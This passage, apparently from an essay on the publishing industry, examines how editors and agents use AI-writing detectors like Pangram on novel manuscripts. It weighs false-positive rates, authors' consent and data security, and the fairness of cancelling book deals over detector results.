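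The table is based on one detector result per novel, but a 90,000-word novel contains 120 stretches of 750 words. If each stretch had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false flag, about 1.2% of novels by honest authors would contain at least one. An editor who rejected a book over any flag would turn away about 113 of the 9,500 honest authors. She should ignore a single flagged stretch, because it is less than 1% of such a novel.

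A detector's false positives probably cluster in certain manuscripts, because a writer whose style resembles AI in chapter 1 is likely to write the same way in chapter 30. Fewer honest authors would then be flagged than if errors were independent across chapters, but those flagged could have flags throughout the book.

A detector's "human" verdict doesn't prove that a person wrote the text, either. Pangram missed up to four in five scientific abstracts that the AI model Muse-Glimmer had rewritten. In Epoch AI's test on fiction, it missed only one of 99 passages in which AI imitated a particular author.

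### What publishers and agents want to do

Friedman reports that Penguin Random House has openly said it uses AI detection. Its contracts require "original" work, and it has trained editorial staff to discuss limits on AI use with authors and illustrators, according to Publishers Weekly. Pangram reminds publishers that the US Copyright Office does not recognize copyright in AI-generated content, so a publisher could pay for exclusive rights that don't exist. At the price Desai and colleagues give, checking a 90,000-word novel costs $45, far less than withdrawing it from bookshops.

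Friedman defends using AI detectors. She thinks that people who call them inaccurate usually rely on old information, haven't paid for Pangram or have tried them only on short passages. In her view, publishers can at least use them to spot when an author may have relied on AI too much. The editor could then say she can tell AI was involved and ask how the author used it. But an editor who asks this treats the author as guilty, even if the author didn't use AI.

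Friedman also doubts that drafts can prove a writer didn't use AI. A writer can give notes and an early draft to a chatbot, then have it repair the plot and rewrite scenes, so someone with eleven drafts may still have used AI heavily. Drafts can even be evidence against an author. Thélyson Orélien's Canadian publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, dropped him after finding evidence of AI use in early versions of a novel that had been longlisted for France's Prix Goncourt.

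She is right that drafts don't prove innocence, but if they carry little weight, and the author's word even less, an honest author whose book Pangram flags has almost no way to clear her name. Running every draft through the detector could help. If the flag first appeared in the ninth draft, for example, that would show which revisions to ask about. With Mertens's consent, O'Keefe or the publisher could have done this before anyone cancelled a deal.

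The Authors Guild wants publishers to disclose how they check manuscripts and to give authors a full opportunity to defend themselves. It says publishers should never cancel a contract because of a detector result alone, and that doing so would be a material breach. These protections would not have helped Mertens much, because her agent withdrew the book.

In *Are Agents Running Your Work Through Pangram?*, the American agent Kate McKean (2026) says she has better things to do than run detectors. She estimates that agents won't do it 99.9% of the time, though she knows of one who rejected a full manuscript over a Pangram result. If a submission seemed AI-written to her, she would turn it down, and if she suspected a client, she would reread the book and talk to them. Her approach keeps manuscripts away from Pangram, but an agent's hunch can also be wrong. Nobody has measured how often, and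 the rejected author would probably never learn the reason.

McKean offers writers a sentence for their query letters that refuses permission to put the work into "any AI detection software or Large Language Models". She doubts it will stop anybody. It could still help an author in a legal dispute in England, as an agent's covering note could. But a publisher that checks everything it buys might decline the book because of the sentence, and few debut novelists could take that risk.

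Kelly Farber is a literary scout, who looks for new books for foreign publishers or film companies. In *Literary agents need a united approach on AI detection*, Farber calls for collective action as AI improves and "industry witch hunts explode". There is a practical case for this. If ten publishers run the same novel through the same detector, ten accounts may hold copies, but the extra checks add little evidence because the detector will usually repeat its mistakes. An agent who refuses to allow detection also has little bargaining power if every other agency accepts it.

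### Whether the objection to ChatGPT also applies to detectors

Wise's complaint about security applies to Pangram as well as ChatGPT, since Pangram is also an outside company that stores the novel. Pangram promises not to train on the text, which makes uploading a manuscript there less risky than uploading it to a personal ChatGPT account and about as risky as using a business account. Authors have to trust Pangram to keep that promise, as they do with OpenAI.

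His other complaint, that editors were no longer considering submissions personally, applies less often to detectors. An editor can't learn from a detector what happens in a novel or whether it is any good. If she checks a book's authorship after reading it and deciding she wants to buy it, she has still considered it personally. The complaint does apply if she checks every submission first and rejects those that fail without reading them.

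Publishers also have a better excuse for using AI to check who wrote a novel than for using it to summarise one. Who wrote a novel is plainly relevant to whether they should buy it, and an editor who can summarise a book after reading it may still be unable to tell whether AI wrote it. These reasons help a publisher argue that authors have implicitly permitted the check, but they don't show that the publisher needed to upload the whole novel.

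A publisher could upload a few chapters instead of the whole manuscript. If AI wrote 10 of a novel's 40 chapters, five chapters chosen at random would include at least one of them 78% of the time. Pangram would then hold about an eighth of the book, and a thief could not reconstruct the plot from those chapters.

The distinction between AI detectors and chatbots is also becoming less useful. Desai and colleagues found that the latest chatbot models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, detect AI writing about as well as Pangram, and that Sol costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. The literary magazine *Granta* had already asked Claude whether AI wrote a prizewinning story that the magazine published. An editor who uploads a submission to ChatGPT can now say she was checking for AI, but the upload carries the same risks whatever she asks.

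An author may not know that their manuscript has been uploaded, whether to ChatGPT or to an AI detector. Jerry Falade lost a $2 million book deal in 2026 when his agents withdrew his book over alleged AI use. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) reports that he denies using AI for anything but research, and says that nobody asked him about it and that he never consented to having the book run through detectors. His agents have not explained how they reached their conclusion. An author may lose one sale because of a ChatGPT summary they never hear about, but a detector's result can spread from one publisher to all the others, as it did with *Wild Horse Country*.

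An agent could easily ask for the author's written consent, then run one check before submitting the novel, delete the text afterwards and offer publishers the report. An author whose book the software wrongly flagged would then find out in private, with time to respond. Some publishers would probably still insist on their own check, since the agent earns nothing unless the book sells.
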